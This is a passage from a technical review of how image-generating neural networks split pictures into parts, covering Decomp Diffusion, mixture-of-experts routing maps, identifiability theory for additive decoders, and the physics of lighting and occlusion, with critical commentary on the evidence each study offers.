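Su, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Image Decomposition with Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model to split pictures into parts without labels. In their method, Decomp Diffusion, an encoder turns the photograph into $K$ short lists of numbers, the codes $z_1$ to $z_K$. The denoising network then runs $K$ times on the same noisy picture, once with each code, and the average of its predictions has to match the noise:

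$$\Big\| \epsilon - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, z_k) \Big\|^2$$

(The published loss has a plain sum, but Su and colleagues average the predictions when they generate pictures.)

Training favours codes that carry different information because each code is too small to hold the whole picture. For faces, each code has 256 numbers, while a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288. If one code could hold the whole picture, all the codes could be copies of it and the average would still be right. When none can, repeating another code's content wastes space and leaves the loss higher than it could be. This explains why the codes differ, but not why one holds hair colour and another skin tone.

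Su and colleagues nevertheless found factors that people can name. They describe the four factors in portraits as facial features, hair colour, skin tone and hair shape. In computer-generated driving scenes, they found shadows, lighting, landscape and objects. In pictures of simple coloured shapes, each code tended to represent one object. As with the nine-branch generator, the researchers chose the names by looking at the results. They also used collections of similar pictures, such as aligned faces, so that the pictures would share elements to find.

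### Scores for the codes

Unlike Brokman and Gilboa, Su and colleagues compared their factors with known properties of the pictures. They used Falcor3D, a set of computer-generated indoor scenes with recorded lighting, camera position and other properties, and calculated two scores, each with a maximum of 100. The mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference between how much the best and second-best numbers in the codes reduce uncertainty about a property. If the best number removes 60 per cent of the uncertainty about the lighting and the second-best removes 35 per cent, the gap is 25. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each property with a different number in the codes and averages the strength of their correlations.

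| Method and size of representation | MIG | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Decomp Diffusion, 32 | 11.7 | 57.7 |
| Decomp Diffusion, 64 | 26.5 | 80.4 |
| Decomp Diffusion, 128 | 13.0 | 80.3 |
| COMET (the earlier method it extends), 64 | 19.6 | 76.6 |
| Best β-VAE, 64 | 10.9 | 66.1 |

Su and colleagues suggest that 32 numbers are too few to hold all the information and 128 are too many to force a separation. Only the MIG supports the claim about 128, since the MCC hardly changes between 64 and 128. A larger representation gives each property more numbers to spread over, which narrows the gap between the best and second-best number for that property and lowers the MIG even if the codes separate the properties just as well. When Su and colleagues compressed the 128 numbers to 64 after training, the MIG rose to 16.6 but the MCC fell to 71.2.

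Neither score tests whether each code has one role, at least when researchers apply it to single numbers within a code. The MIG could be perfect even if the first code held lighting in one number and camera position in another, while the second code held nothing. Scoring each code as a whole would come closer to testing specialisation.

Using several codes also improved the reconstructed pictures. Su and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. On portraits, it was 16.5 with several codes and 30.1 with one. But several codes can hold more information than one code of the same length, so this improvement doesn't prove that the division is better.

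When Su and colleagues changed the number of codes, some factors, such as facial features, reappeared, but others were different. With too many codes, they found duplicates. In Brokman and Gilboa's toy problems, most of the extra branches contributed nothing instead. The difference may arise because Su and colleagues' model averages the codes' contributions, so a code that contributes zero still pulls the result towards zero. When Su and colleagues let the model learn a weight for each of six codes, it gave some less weight than others.

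The method found no meaningful factors in driving scenes or simple shapes when it used Stable Diffusion, a large pretrained image generator, without further training. It did separate sharpness, smoothness and colour tone when it used a version trained further on 100 Van Gogh paintings. A model's ability to remove noise is therefore not enough for this method to find a division that people can name.

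### Why an average of predictions is not a sum of pictures

Decomp Diffusion uses one network for all its predictions and varies only the code, whereas each branch in a plain sum of branches has its own weights. Two identical codes therefore give identical predictions. The lasting specialisation is in the encoder, which has to put the same kind of information in the same code for every photograph.

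Su and colleagues make the picture for each single code by running the whole denoising process with that code alone, so these pictures also don't add up to the final image. Suppose one code gives a picture of a red cube and another a green ball. Averaging the two pictures would give a pale cube and a pale ball, each half blended into the background. The model instead averages the predictions at every denoising step, which can produce a picture with both objects solid. In one demonstration, Su and colleagues combined all the codes from two pictures of four objects each and got a scene with eight objects.

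This works because the predictions affect one another through the picture. After each step, the network receives a partly cleaned picture that depends on all the codes, so its next prediction with the cube code can take the ball into account. Brokman and Gilboa's branches don't affect one another in this way, but their components still add up exactly.

Averaging predictions creates the same need for compensation as summing them. Suppose a pixel should have brightness 0.8, only one of four codes contains information about it, and the other three predictions default to an average of 0.5. The informed prediction then has to be 1.7, since $(1.7 + 3 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.8$. That is brighter than white, so a single prediction needn't be a plausible picture by itself.

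Both methods combine several parallel predictions into one result and train on that result, and both can produce overlapping factors, such as shadows on objects. But Decomp Diffusion deliberately limits the information in each code, so its results don't show that separate networks will divide a picture without such a limit.

### Swapping codes between pictures

If one code holds only hair shape, replacing it with the corresponding code from another portrait should give the same person with different hair. Wang, Anand and colleagues turned this into a training signal in *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026). They randomly mix the codes of two pictures and train a discriminator to distinguish predictions made with mixed codes from predictions made with one picture's codes. The encoder and the denoising network learn to make the two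 kinds of prediction indistinguishable while keeping the original denoising loss low.

Wang and colleagues compared this with their own version of Decomp Diffusion by generating 10,000 recombined pictures for each dataset and measuring their FID against the original pictures:

| Dataset | Decomp Diffusion | With the discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 82.7 ± 19.4 | 44.0 ± 0.8 |
| Indoor scenes (Falcor3D) | 157.1 ± 9.5 | 130.2 ± 3.6 |
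| Driving scenes | 88.5 ± 3.8 | 84.2 ± 0.2 |
| Simple shapes | 25.7 ± 3.8 | 24.2 ± 0.2 |

These figures are for recombined pictures, so they aren't comparable with Su and colleagues' score of 16.5 for reconstructions. The gain is large for portraits and clear for the indoor scenes. For simple shapes it is less than half the baseline's variation, so that result alone is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues also report a higher MIG and MCC on the indoor scenes.

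Realistic recombinations don't prove that the codes hold different information. If one code held the whole picture and the others held nothing, swapping codes between two pictures would reproduce the content of one of them, and the result would still look real. The codes therefore have to be too small for any one of them to hold the whole picture. The discriminator can also have too much influence. Portraits and indoor scenes became slightly worse at the highest discriminator weight that Wang and colleagues plotted.

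In an experiment without images, Wang and colleagues found that recombined samples could be almost as close to the data as real ones even when the representation matched the true factors imperfectly. They started with three independent factors of two numbers each, mixed them with a random linear transformation, and trained a second transformation using only the discriminator's feedback. On a squared-distance measure of how far samples lay from the real data, real samples scored 3.99. Samples made by swapping parts of the representation scored 7.64 before training and 4.10 after. The MCC, which measures how well the representation matches the true factors (on a scale from 0 to 1 here), rose only from 0.60 to 0.76.

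### Sending patches to experts

Many recent diffusion models are transformers. They cut a compressed version of the picture into small patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. The patches pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward network then processes each patch separately.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces that feed-forward network with many smaller ones. A router scores how well each expert suits each patch, and the block adds up the outputs of the selected experts:

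$$h = u + \sum_{i} E_i^{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{j} g_j\, E_j(u)$$

Here $u$ is the list of numbers for one patch, $g_j$ is the weight the router gives expert $j$ (zero if it isn't selected), and the shared experts process every patch. The experts have separate parameters and the block adds their outputs, as in a sum of branches. But the result is a list of internal numbers that later blocks process, so nobody can view an expert's contribution directly as part of the picture.

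Nucleus AI's *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a generator of this type with 17 billion weights, of which it uses about 2 billion at a time. It has 64 routed experts and one shared expert in 29 of its 32 blocks. The router gives each expert the patches that score highest for it, up to a fixed quota, instead of letting each patch choose its experts. At the highest training resolution, a square picture has about 4,096 patches. In most blocks each expert takes 128 of them, so each patch goes to two routed experts on average. Because of the quota, every expert processes patches in every picture, whether or not it has specialised.

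Routing in diffusion models can also fail in a way that looks like specialisation. The network rescales each patch's numbers according to the noise level, and their overall size can differ by a factor of ten between nearly clean and very noisy pictures. According to Nucleus AI, if the router receives these rescaled numbers, the noise level dominates its scores, and it assigns patches to experts according to the step, regardless of what the patches show. Nucleus AI therefore gives the router the patch without this rescaling, plus the noise level as a separate input. The noise level should still have some influence, because experts in coarse structure are more useful in early steps and experts in detail are more useful in late ones.

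Some designers set this division over time by hand. *Expert Race* (2025) describes earlier systems that split denoising into stages and train a different model for each. It also describes systems that learn which experts should process which patches, and is itself one of these.

### What the routing maps show

Nucleus AI examined the routing in three generated pictures: decorative lettering, a helicopter and a portrait. One set of maps shows how many experts processed each patch, averaged over all 29 blocks and 50 denoising steps. In the portrait, the eyes, lips and edge of the hair received the most experts, and the blurred wall received few. Maps from early steps were diffuse, while those from the last steps followed outlines and fine detail.

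These maps show how the model distributes its computation across the image, but not what each expert does. Many experts processing the same eye patch is the opposite of one expert specialising in eyes.

In a second, more informative set of maps, Nucleus AI counted how many different experts had the highest score for each patch at some point during the 50 steps. The count ranged from 3 to 9 and was lower for faces, lettering and the helicopter than for backgrounds. So the leading expert changes less often for the main subject, which is some evidence of a stable division within one picture. Finding an expert in eyes would require checking whether the same expert scores highest on the eyes of many different people.

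Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *MoECa* by mapping individual experts. They wanted to speed up generation, and made it up to 2.93 times as fast by reusing an expert's output from an earlier step. In the model DSMoE-S-E16, they counted how often each expert received each patch. Some experts responded mainly to small regions with complex structure, while others covered broad, smooth areas such as backgrounds. Some were active mostly at particular stages of denoising, and others throughout.

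A network could separate complex regions from smooth ones without recognising objects, since a simple measure of local contrast would separate most whiskers from most sky. Li and colleagues also counted over all the mixture-of-experts layers. If they added the counts for experts with the same number in different layers, each map combines several unrelated networks, because experts, like branches, are numbered arbitrarily. A separate map for each layer would avoid this.

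Position could also explain part of such a map. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (2025) reports evidence that routers use a token's position as well as its meaning (a token is one item in a transformer's input, such as a word or an image patch). In centred portraits the eyes are usually near the middle, so an expert or branch that specialises in the middle of the frame could be mistaken for one that specialises in eyes.

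Neither Nucleus AI nor Li and colleagues compare these experts with labelled parts, so their maps don't show whether any expert specialises in eyes or whiskers. The comparison would be simple for Nucleus-Image, because each expert's quota gives an exact baseline. If the eyes cover 41 of the 4,096 patches, an expert that takes 128 patches at random will receive 1.3 eye patches on average. An expert that regularly received 30 would have about 23 times the number expected by chance.

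### Selected examples and null results

Research on language models shows why a few striking experts don't establish a general pattern. *ST-MoE* (2022) found experts for punctuation, verbs and proper names in the part of the model that processes the input, but these came from a larger set of examples, many with no clear speciality. Specialisation was far less noticeable in the part that produces the output.

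Researchers still disagree about what such experts do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one group that thinks they specialise in broad subjects, such as coding or biology, and another that thinks they mostly handle surface features of grammar. Its own analysis suggests that they specialise in narrow tasks, such as patent and legal citations. As with the horses in Brokman and Gilboa's classifier, the answer depends partly on how finely researchers divide the tasks.

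In *TAG-MoE*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary routing in image generators prevents meaningful specialisation, at least by task, because the router receives only local features and no information about what the user wants. This overstates the problem, since attention layers have already mixed information from the instruction and other patches into each patch. Xu and colleagues added a loss that trains routing patterns to predict labels such as "local editing" or "identity preservation". They report that experts then "naturally develop" related specialities, but the loss directly rewards this specialisation.

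### Experts with assigned roles

For facial parts, designers can simply assign the roles. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Global and Local Experts with Diffusion Transformer*, did so in a system called Face-MoGLE, which generates a portrait from a text description and a map that labels each facial region. They split the map into one mask per region, such as the hair or the nose, and give each mask to its own local expert. A global expert receives the whole map. With $c_0$ for the encoded map and $c_i$ for the encoded mask of region $i$, the guidance for the diffusion model is

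$$C = \omega_0\, E_0(c_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\, E_i(c_i)$$

The weights $\omega$ sum to 1 at each position and change during denoising. Zou and colleagues' maps of these weights emphasise different regions at different stages. The maps show when the model relies on the nose expert, but that expert's link to noses comes from the mask it receives. The expert only processes this mask to guide the diffusion model, which draws the nose.

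Of these systems, Decomp Diffusion is the closest parallel to Brokman and Gilboa's named components, because it finds facial features and lighting without labels. The routed models resemble their network more closely in having separate weights for each part, but the published maps for these models mostly concern complexity, background and denoising stage.

| Work | What the parts divide | What drives the division | Labels | What the researchers measured |
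|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokman and Gilboa | Changes to the picture, among nine networks | Starting weights and training; different inputs in one version | Domains, such as cats and dogs | Mostly pictures of components |
| Su and colleagues | Information, among codes for one network | Narrow codes | None | Reconstruction quality; match between codes and scene properties |
| Wang and colleagues | Information, among codes for one network | Narrow codes and a discriminator for mixed codes | None | Realism of recombined pictures; match with scene properties |
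| Nucleus AI | Patches, among 64 experts per block | Learned router with quotas | Captions, but no part labels | Experts per patch and changes of leading expert, in three pictures |
| Li and colleagues | Patches, among routed experts | Learned router | No part labels | Where and when each expert is active |
| Xu and colleagues | Image-editing tasks, among four experts per layer | Loss that links routing to tasks | Task labels | Quality of edits; experts' task preferences |
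| Zou and colleagues | Regions of a face map, among local experts | One mask per expert | Facial regions | Picture quality; maps of the experts' weights |

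## What the components reveal about the representation

If a component looks like fur, the generator may represent fur separately from the rest of the animal. The component could also come from an arbitrary split of the picture, one of many that would have worked equally well.

### The ambiguity of a sum

Take any function $h$ that turns a photograph into an image, add its output to one component and subtract it from another:

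$$f(x) = R + \big(v_1(x) + h(x)\big) + \big(v_2(x) - h(x)\big) + v_3(x) + \dots + v_9(x)$$

Adding an image $h(x)$ to the first component and subtracting it from the second leaves the finished image unchanged for every photograph, because the two copies of $h(x)$ cancel. If $h(x)$ is the whiskers that branch 2 draws, this change moves the whiskers from the second component to the first. If $h(x)$ is a picture of a teapot, the first component gains a teapot and the second gains its negative, but neither appears in the finished picture of the cat. Eight of the nine components could be any images, as long as the ninth is chosen so that all nine still add up to the finished image.

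Real branches have less freedom than this, because slim networks that start from random weights are unlikely to arrive at matching teapots. The design and training narrow the possible splits, but the resulting split could still have little to do with how parts make up an animal or a face. There would be a stronger reason to trust the components if the decomposition were identifiable, meaning that the data and the form of the model allow only one answer, apart from harmless changes such as reordering.

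One way to achieve this is to restrict what each branch receives. Suppose a picture depends on two quantities, $a$ and $b$, which vary freely, and that the first branch receives only $a$ and the second only $b$. $h$ can cancel only if both branches can compute it. The first branch can't compute anything that changes with $b$, and the second can't compute anything that changes with $a$, so $h$ has to be the same image for every input. One branch could still add a fixed stain that the other subtracts, but they could no longer do this with whiskers that differ from cat to cat.

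### Additive decoders

This argument assumes that somebody has already separated $a$ from $b$. A network that learns from pictures has to find such quantities by itself, and it could easily mix them. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that the network can't mix them under certain conditions.

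In their setting, a true decoder $f$ turns a list of hidden variables $z$ into a picture $x$. The variables fall into separate blocks, such as the position of one ball and the position of another, and each block produces its own image:

$$x = f(z) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

A decoder of this form is called additive. In the learner, an encoder network $\hat g$ compresses each picture into a list of learned variables $u$, and a decoder network $\hat f$, which is also additive, redraws the picture from them. Training optimises only reconstruction accuracy and uses no labels for the balls.

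The first theorem assumes that both decoders are smooth and never give the same picture for two different lists of variables, that the encoder is continuous, and that the true decoder is "sufficiently nonlinear". If reconstruction is exact,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| x - \hat f(\hat g(x)) \big\|^2 = 0,$$

then the learner recovers the blocks locally. That is, near any given picture, each true block changes with only one learned block.

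The proof is short when there are two blocks of one variable each. Write $z_1 = m_1(u)$ and $z_2 = m_2(u)$ for the true variables as functions of the learned ones. Exact reconstruction means that

$$f_1(m_1(u)) + f_2(m_2(u)) = \hat f_1(u_1) + \hat f_2(u_2)$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to $u_1$ and then $u_2$. The right side becomes zero, because neither of its terms contains both variables. The left side gives

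$$\sum_{i=1}^{2} \left[ f_i'\, \frac{\partial^2 m_i}{\partial u_1 \partial u_2} + f_i''\, \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial u_1}\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial u_2} \right] = 0$$

Each $f_i'$ and $f_i''$ is an image describing how the pixels change as ball $i$ moves. Sufficient nonlinearity means that the four images $f_1'$, $f_1''$, $f_2'$ and $f_2''$ are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them is zero only if every weight is zero. Every coefficient in the equation must therefore be zero, including the product of $\partial m_i/\partial u_1$ and $\partial m_i/\partial u_2$. At least one of those two derivatives is then zero, so each true variable depends on at most one learned variable.

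"Locally" leaves room for a swap. The first learned variable could follow the red ball in one set of pictures and the blue ball in another. The second theorem excludes this by adding two conditions. The hidden variables of the training pictures must form a connected set, so that a continuous path through the set links any two pictures, and each block's decoder must give different images for different values of its block. The learner then recovers the blocks globally, and each learned decoder copies a true one:

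$$\hat f^{(B)}(u_B) = f^{(\pi(B))}\big(m_{\pi(B)}(u_B)\big) + c^{(B)}, \qquad \sum_B c^{(B)} = 0$$

Here $\pi$ is the pairing between learned and true blocks, which is the same for every picture. The constant images $c^{(B)}$ are fixed amounts that can still be added to one branch's output and subtracted from another's. The theorem also doesn't determine the coordinates within each block, so a learner could describe a ball's position by its height and distance from the left, or by coordinates along two diagonals.

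### Why the pictures must be nonlinear

Lachapelle and colleagues use a linear decoder to show why the nonlinearity condition is needed. If $f(z) = Az$ for some table of numbers $A$, the learner can choose any invertible table $V$ and use $\hat f(u) = AVu$. Both decoders are additive, because every linear function is, and reconstruction is exact. But the true variables are related to the learned ones by $z = Vu$, and $V$ can mix the blocks in any way.

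Lighting gives a concrete example. Let $p$ be a face under a left-hand lamp and $q$ the same face under a right-hand lamp. With both lamps on at brightnesses $z_1$ and $z_2$, the light reaching the camera is

$$z_1 p + z_2 q = (z_1 + z_2)\,\frac{p+q}{2} + (z_1 - z_2)\,\frac{p-q}{2}$$

Photographs lit by two lamps can be described with one component per lamp, or with one component for the total light and another for the difference between the two sides. Both descriptions make sense to people and fit every photograph equally well, but only the first matches the lamps. If only the lamps' brightness varied, the theory would not guarantee that a network finds the separate lamps, even with separate inputs and perfect reconstruction. Photographs with moving lamps might satisfy the theory's condition, because moving a lamp changes the pattern of light nonlinearly.

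### Two balls

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of two coloured balls. In the simpler version, the balls move only up and down. In the harder one, they move in two dimensions, and the researchers discarded any picture in which one ball hid part of the other. They compared an additive decoder with a single network that receives all the variables at once, and trained each ten times from different random starting weights.

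Their latent matching score measures how well the learned blocks predict the true ones. With $s_{B,B'}$ for how well learned block $B'$ predicts true block $B$, and $\ell$ for the number of blocks, it is

$$\text{LMS} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_B s_{B,\pi(B)}$$

For single heights, $s$ is the strength of the rank correlation, which is perfect if the learned variable always rises, or always falls, with the true height. For positions in two dimensions, $s$ is the share of variation that a regression tree (a simple prediction method) explains. The table gives averages on a scale up to 100, with standard errors.

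| Pictures | Non-additive decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only | 70.6 ± 5.2 | 91.5 ± 3.6 |
| Heights only, combinations absent from training | 73.7 ± 4.6 | 89.5 ± 5.0 |
| Two dimensions, independent positions | 53.9 ± 7.6 | 92.2 ± 4.9 |
| Two dimensions, dependent positions | 78.1 ± 2.9 | 99.9 ± 0.02 |

A score of 70 is worse than it sounds, because a learned variable that mixed two independent heights equally would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with each. The last row is the most striking because the additive decoder separated the variables even though the first ball's position determined which quarter of the picture the second ball occupied. Many methods can separate variables only when they are independent.

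Both kinds of decoder redrew the pictures accurately, so accurate reconstruction alone doesn't show that a network has separated the balls. Each of the additive decoder's two parts was as large as the whole non-additive decoder. This size advantage probably doesn't explain the gap, since both reconstruction errors were so small, but a larger non-additive decoder would have made the comparison fairer.

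The additive averages fall short of 100 mainly because of a few bad runs. The worst run on independent positions drew only one of the balls. In good runs, each part of the decoder drew only one ball, but the separate images also contained visible stains, the constants $c^{(B)}$, which vanished when the images were added together. Anyone who looked at one part alone might have tried to interpret a meaningless stain.

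Lachapelle and colleagues also broke the connectedness condition by keeping the second ball out of the middle of its range. The average score fell to 69.5, but the median run still appeared to have one learned variable for each ball. Its score was low because one variable did not rise and fall steadily with the ball's height. The drop in the average is therefore weaker evidence for the condition than it first appears.

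### Recombining what the network has learned

In the training pictures where the balls' heights varied, the two balls were never both in the upper half. Each ball appeared there while the other was low, so each part of the additive decoder learned to draw its own ball at every height. Adding the two parts gave correct pictures with both balls high. The non-additive decoder did not produce good pictures of this kind, even in its best run.

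Lachapelle and colleagues use the second theorem to prove that if the learned parts match the true ones wherever each block has appeared in training, their sum is also right for new combinations of blocks. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) likewise treats recombination as a problem of identifiability, and examines when a model recovers the variables for each object in combinations absent from its training data.

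The guarantee has limits even for balls. Some new combinations, such as two balls in the same place, are impossible, but an additive decoder would draw them anyway. The decoder also can't show one ball passing in front of another, because the image of the ball behind would have to change while its position stayed the same.

You could try the same operation on the branched generator by taking cat B and replacing its whisker component with cat A's:

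$$R(x_B) + \sum_{k \neq w} v_k(x_B) + v_w(x_A)$$

Here $w$ is the index of the whisker branch. If the component holds only whiskers and the heads line up, cat B should appear with cat A's whiskers. Patches of cat A's fur, or holes where cat B's whiskers were, would show that the network does not represent whiskers separately. Nobody has reported running this test.

### Where the guarantee stops

The branched generator resembles an additive decoder only in its final step. The conditions that make the theorems work are mostly absent:

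| | Two-ball decoder | Nine-branch generator |
|---|---|---|
| Input to each part | Its own block of one or two numbers | The whole photograph, or one band of its detail |
| Contents of the pictures | Two balls, neither hiding the other | Photographs in which whiskers hide fur |
| Training | Reconstruct each picture | Satisfy the discriminator |
| Range of pictures | Connected in the main experiments | Cats, dogs and wild animals, perhaps with gaps between them |

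The difference in inputs matters most. In the plainer version of the generator, every branch receives the whole photograph, so they could all in principle compute the same $h(x)$, which leaves the ambiguity entirely unresolved.

Separate bands of detail restrict the branches, but not enough. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) analyses the same problem in models that predict time series by adding up terms. If two terms share a variable, you can add any function of it to one term and subtract it from the other without changing the total. The bands have no pixels in common, but they come from the same cat, so a network could probably locate the muzzle from either the fine band or a coarser one. Both branches could then draw the same muzzle in the same place, one as a positive image and the other as a negative.

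A block in the ball experiments has very few numbers, while a band has as many as the photograph. The small network that produces the bands trains along with the branches, and the loss does not stop it from putting information about the whole animal into several bands. Decomp Diffusion's narrow codes are closer to separate blocks, but it does not make a picture by adding together one image per code.

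The adversarial loss removes the other condition the theorems rely on, because the discriminator may accept many different dogs for the same cat. Even the sum of the components is then not fixed, so the components are less constrained than in the theory. Brokman and Gilboa show photographs that the generator reproduced closely, but close reproductions don't make the adversarial loss a reconstruction loss.

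If the animal domains form separate groups, local recovery also wouldn't guarantee that a branch draws the same part in every group. One branch could draw fur in cats and eyes in dogs, which would be consistent with both theorems because no path through the training pictures would link the two groups. Comparing each branch's role across the domains would show whether this happens.

The published components may still not be arbitrary, because random weights, limited capacity and gradient descent could favour one kind of split strongly enough to produce it every time. Kuskova and colleagues suggest checking their own models by fitting each one twice from different starting weights. The interactions they found were stable in air-quality data from Beijing but not in a set of development indicators. For the branched generator, disagreement between runs would be strong evidence against a unique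 split, though agreement wouldn't show that the split follows the parts of an animal.

### Light that adds and light that multiplies

Whatever training does, a sum may or may not be suitable for the components that Brokman and Gilboa named. For lighting, this depends on the kind of light.

Diffuse light enters a surface and comes back out with the surface's colour. *Revisiting Deep Intrinsic Image Decompositions* (2017) uses the standard formula for it, in which each pixel is the product of the surface's reflectance $A$ (the share of light it sends back) and the shading $S$ (the amount of light that falls on it). Specular light bounces off the top of the surface instead. On skin and most other non-metals it keeps roughly the colour of the lamp. According to *LightCity* (2026), models of purely diffuse surfaces can't handle such reflections, so later models add a separate term, $C$:

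$$I = A \times S + C$$

When components are summed, one of them can isolate specular light. A highlight that adds 0.1 to a pixel adds the same amount whether the skin underneath is dark or pale, so the component needs no information about the skin.

Diffuse light doesn't separate in this way. Suppose the light on a face doubles from 0.5 to 1. A mole with a reflectance of 0.2 goes from 0.1 to 0.2, while pale skin with a reflectance of 0.8 goes from 0.4 to 0.8. The lighting component must add 0.1 to the mole and 0.4 to the skin around it, so it contains a picture of the mole. In general, a change in shading $\Delta S$ adds $A \times \Delta S$, where $A$ is the reflectance at each point, and this product contains the whole pattern of the surface.

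This can be tested without new photographs. Moles, freckles and lips should be visible in the component for diffuse light if it reproduces this physics. If the component is smooth across them, it contains only part of the light's effect, and other branches have to supply the rest. On an even patch of cheek, the component would look like pure light either way, because the reflectance hardly varies there.

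Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, because $\log(A \times S) = \log A + \log S$. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theory covers this case, since anyone who knows the transformation can undo it before training. A generator that added its branches on a logarithmic scale could therefore have one component for diffuse light and another for reflectance. But the specular term would no longer be additive, as the table shows for the same two surfaces.

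| Change | Mole (reflectance 0.2) | Pale skin (reflectance 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse light doubles, in brightness | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Diffuse light doubles, in powers of two | +1 | +1 |
| Highlight of 0.1 appears, in brightness | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Highlight of 0.1 appears, in powers of two | +1 | +0.32 |

No single scale makes both diffuse light and highlights additive. One pixel also isn't enough to distinguish them. On the mole, doubling the diffuse light and adding the highlight both raise the pixel from 0.1 to 0.2. *Measured Albedo in the Wild* (2023) describes the error that comes from treating a highlight as shading. If a dark, glossy surface has a reflectance of 0.05 and a highlight brings the pixel to 0.8, dividing the pixel value by the reflectance gives a shading of 16, even if the true shading is 0.6. The paper's shading score excludes glossy areas for this reason.

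Cameras usually store the brightness in a photograph on a curved scale that uses more of its range for dark tones. A common approximation raises the true brightness to the power 1/2.2. A highlight that adds 0.3 to the true brightness raises the stored value by about 0.25 on skin of brightness 0.2, but by about 0.17 on skin of brightness 0.5. Because the branches add stored values, even a perfect specular component would depend somewhat on the skin underneath.

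### Smooth shading and sharp texture

Separating shading from reflectance is ambiguous even with the right formula, because halving one and doubling the other gives the same picture. *Revisiting Deep Intrinsic Image Decompositions* points out that infinitely many solutions exist. Choosing one requires assumptions about surfaces and light. *Intrinsic Image Decomposition using Paradigms* (2020) describes a family of methods, with roots in Edwin Land's 1959 work, that attributes large local changes in brightness to reflectance and small ones to shading.

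The generator could separate diffuse light from texture by the same rule. One branch might add gentle changes in brightness and another sharp ones, without estimating the light source's position. This would often give sensible results on faces, because brightness changes gradually across a curved cheek and sharply at the eyelashes. But it would group a soft blush with light and the sharp edge of a nose's shadow with texture. A photograph with a hard shadow across a cheek would be a good test, since a branch that represents light should include the shadow's edge.

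### Whiskers that hide fur

Fur and whiskers raise a different problem, because a whisker replaces the fur behind it in the picture instead of adding to it. If $w$ is the brightness of the whisker, $b$ the brightness of the fur and $m$ the share of the pixel that the whisker covers, the pixel's brightness is

$$(1-m)\,b + m\,w = b + m\,(w - b)$$

The second term, which a whisker component has to add, depends on the fur. A white whisker of brightness 0.9 needs +0.6 in front of fur of brightness 0.3, but only +0.4 in front of fur of brightness 0.5. A striped coat would therefore leave a trace of its stripes along every whisker in the component.

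This is why an additive decoder with separate blocks can't show one object in front of another. The branched generator can, because its whisker branch can receive the whole photograph and subtract the right amount of fur. But a branch with access to everything isn't guaranteed a unique role. Separate inputs would support that guarantee, but they would make it impossible to draw overlapping objects correctly. The decoders that researchers normally use to separate objects handle overlap with masks that depend on all the objects at once, which puts these decoders outside the additive theory. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) gives results for a wider class of functions, whose parts interact up to a chosen order.

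In the version of the generator with separate bands, the fine band may already contain the correct amount, because the smoothing network's bands hold the difference between a hair and the fur around it, $w - b$. A branch that passed its band through unchanged would then draw whiskers correctly on every coat, without distinguishing them from other thin lines. Spatial scale alone could therefore explain the split between whiskers and broader fur texture. The comparison with frequency bands would test this explanation.

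A more direct test would be to draw a thin white line, matching the whiskers in width and contrast, across a cat's forehead. If the line appears in the whisker component as strongly as the whiskers do, "fine pale lines" is a better name for that component. If the line is missing from it, or appears in the fur component instead, the generator distinguishes whiskers by something besides their fineness, such as their position on the face.

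### The same picture from different insides

If the whisker component passed all these tests, we would know what the branch draws but not how it represents whiskers internally. The component is only the last step of a deep network, and very different computations can produce the same image.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Feeding in every position produces the whole picture. Any neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture in the same way, so the whole computation is visible.

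Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved the first network by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 images at a time. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

The two networks produce effectively identical pictures of a skull, but their internal neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network builds the two halves of the skull from an irregular patchwork, and they match only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the picture and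 usually broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single concept, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. They selected which weight changes to show in the paper but published the full set. They also checked that the disorder was not just a result of looking at neurons one at a time.

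The two skull networks are enough to show that a picture doesn't determine the representation behind it. Two branches could likewise produce the same whisker component by quite different means. But one skull can't show that image generators in general have fractured representations, and the two networks differ in more than their training method, since people selected the evolved pictures over many generations.

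A branch might have one internal feature that controls whisker length on both cheeks, or a separate feature for each cheek. StarGAN v2's generator is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position, so a branch of this type can reuse some of its weights across the face. But whiskers slant in opposite directions on the two cheeks, and a filter tuned to one slant responds poorly to the other, so the branch could well have learned each side separately.

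Brokman and Gilboa's sweeps multiply the finished component by a number, so all the whiskers get stronger together, however the branch computes them. The sweeps therefore can't show how the branch represents whiskers. To test that, experimenters would have to change individual weights or internal activity and measure the whiskers on each cheek across many cats. If one change lengthened the whiskers on both sides without affecting the fur, the branch would have something close to a single, separate representation of whisker length. If every change affected only one side, or disturbed the fur as well, the computation behind the neat component would be fractured or entangled.

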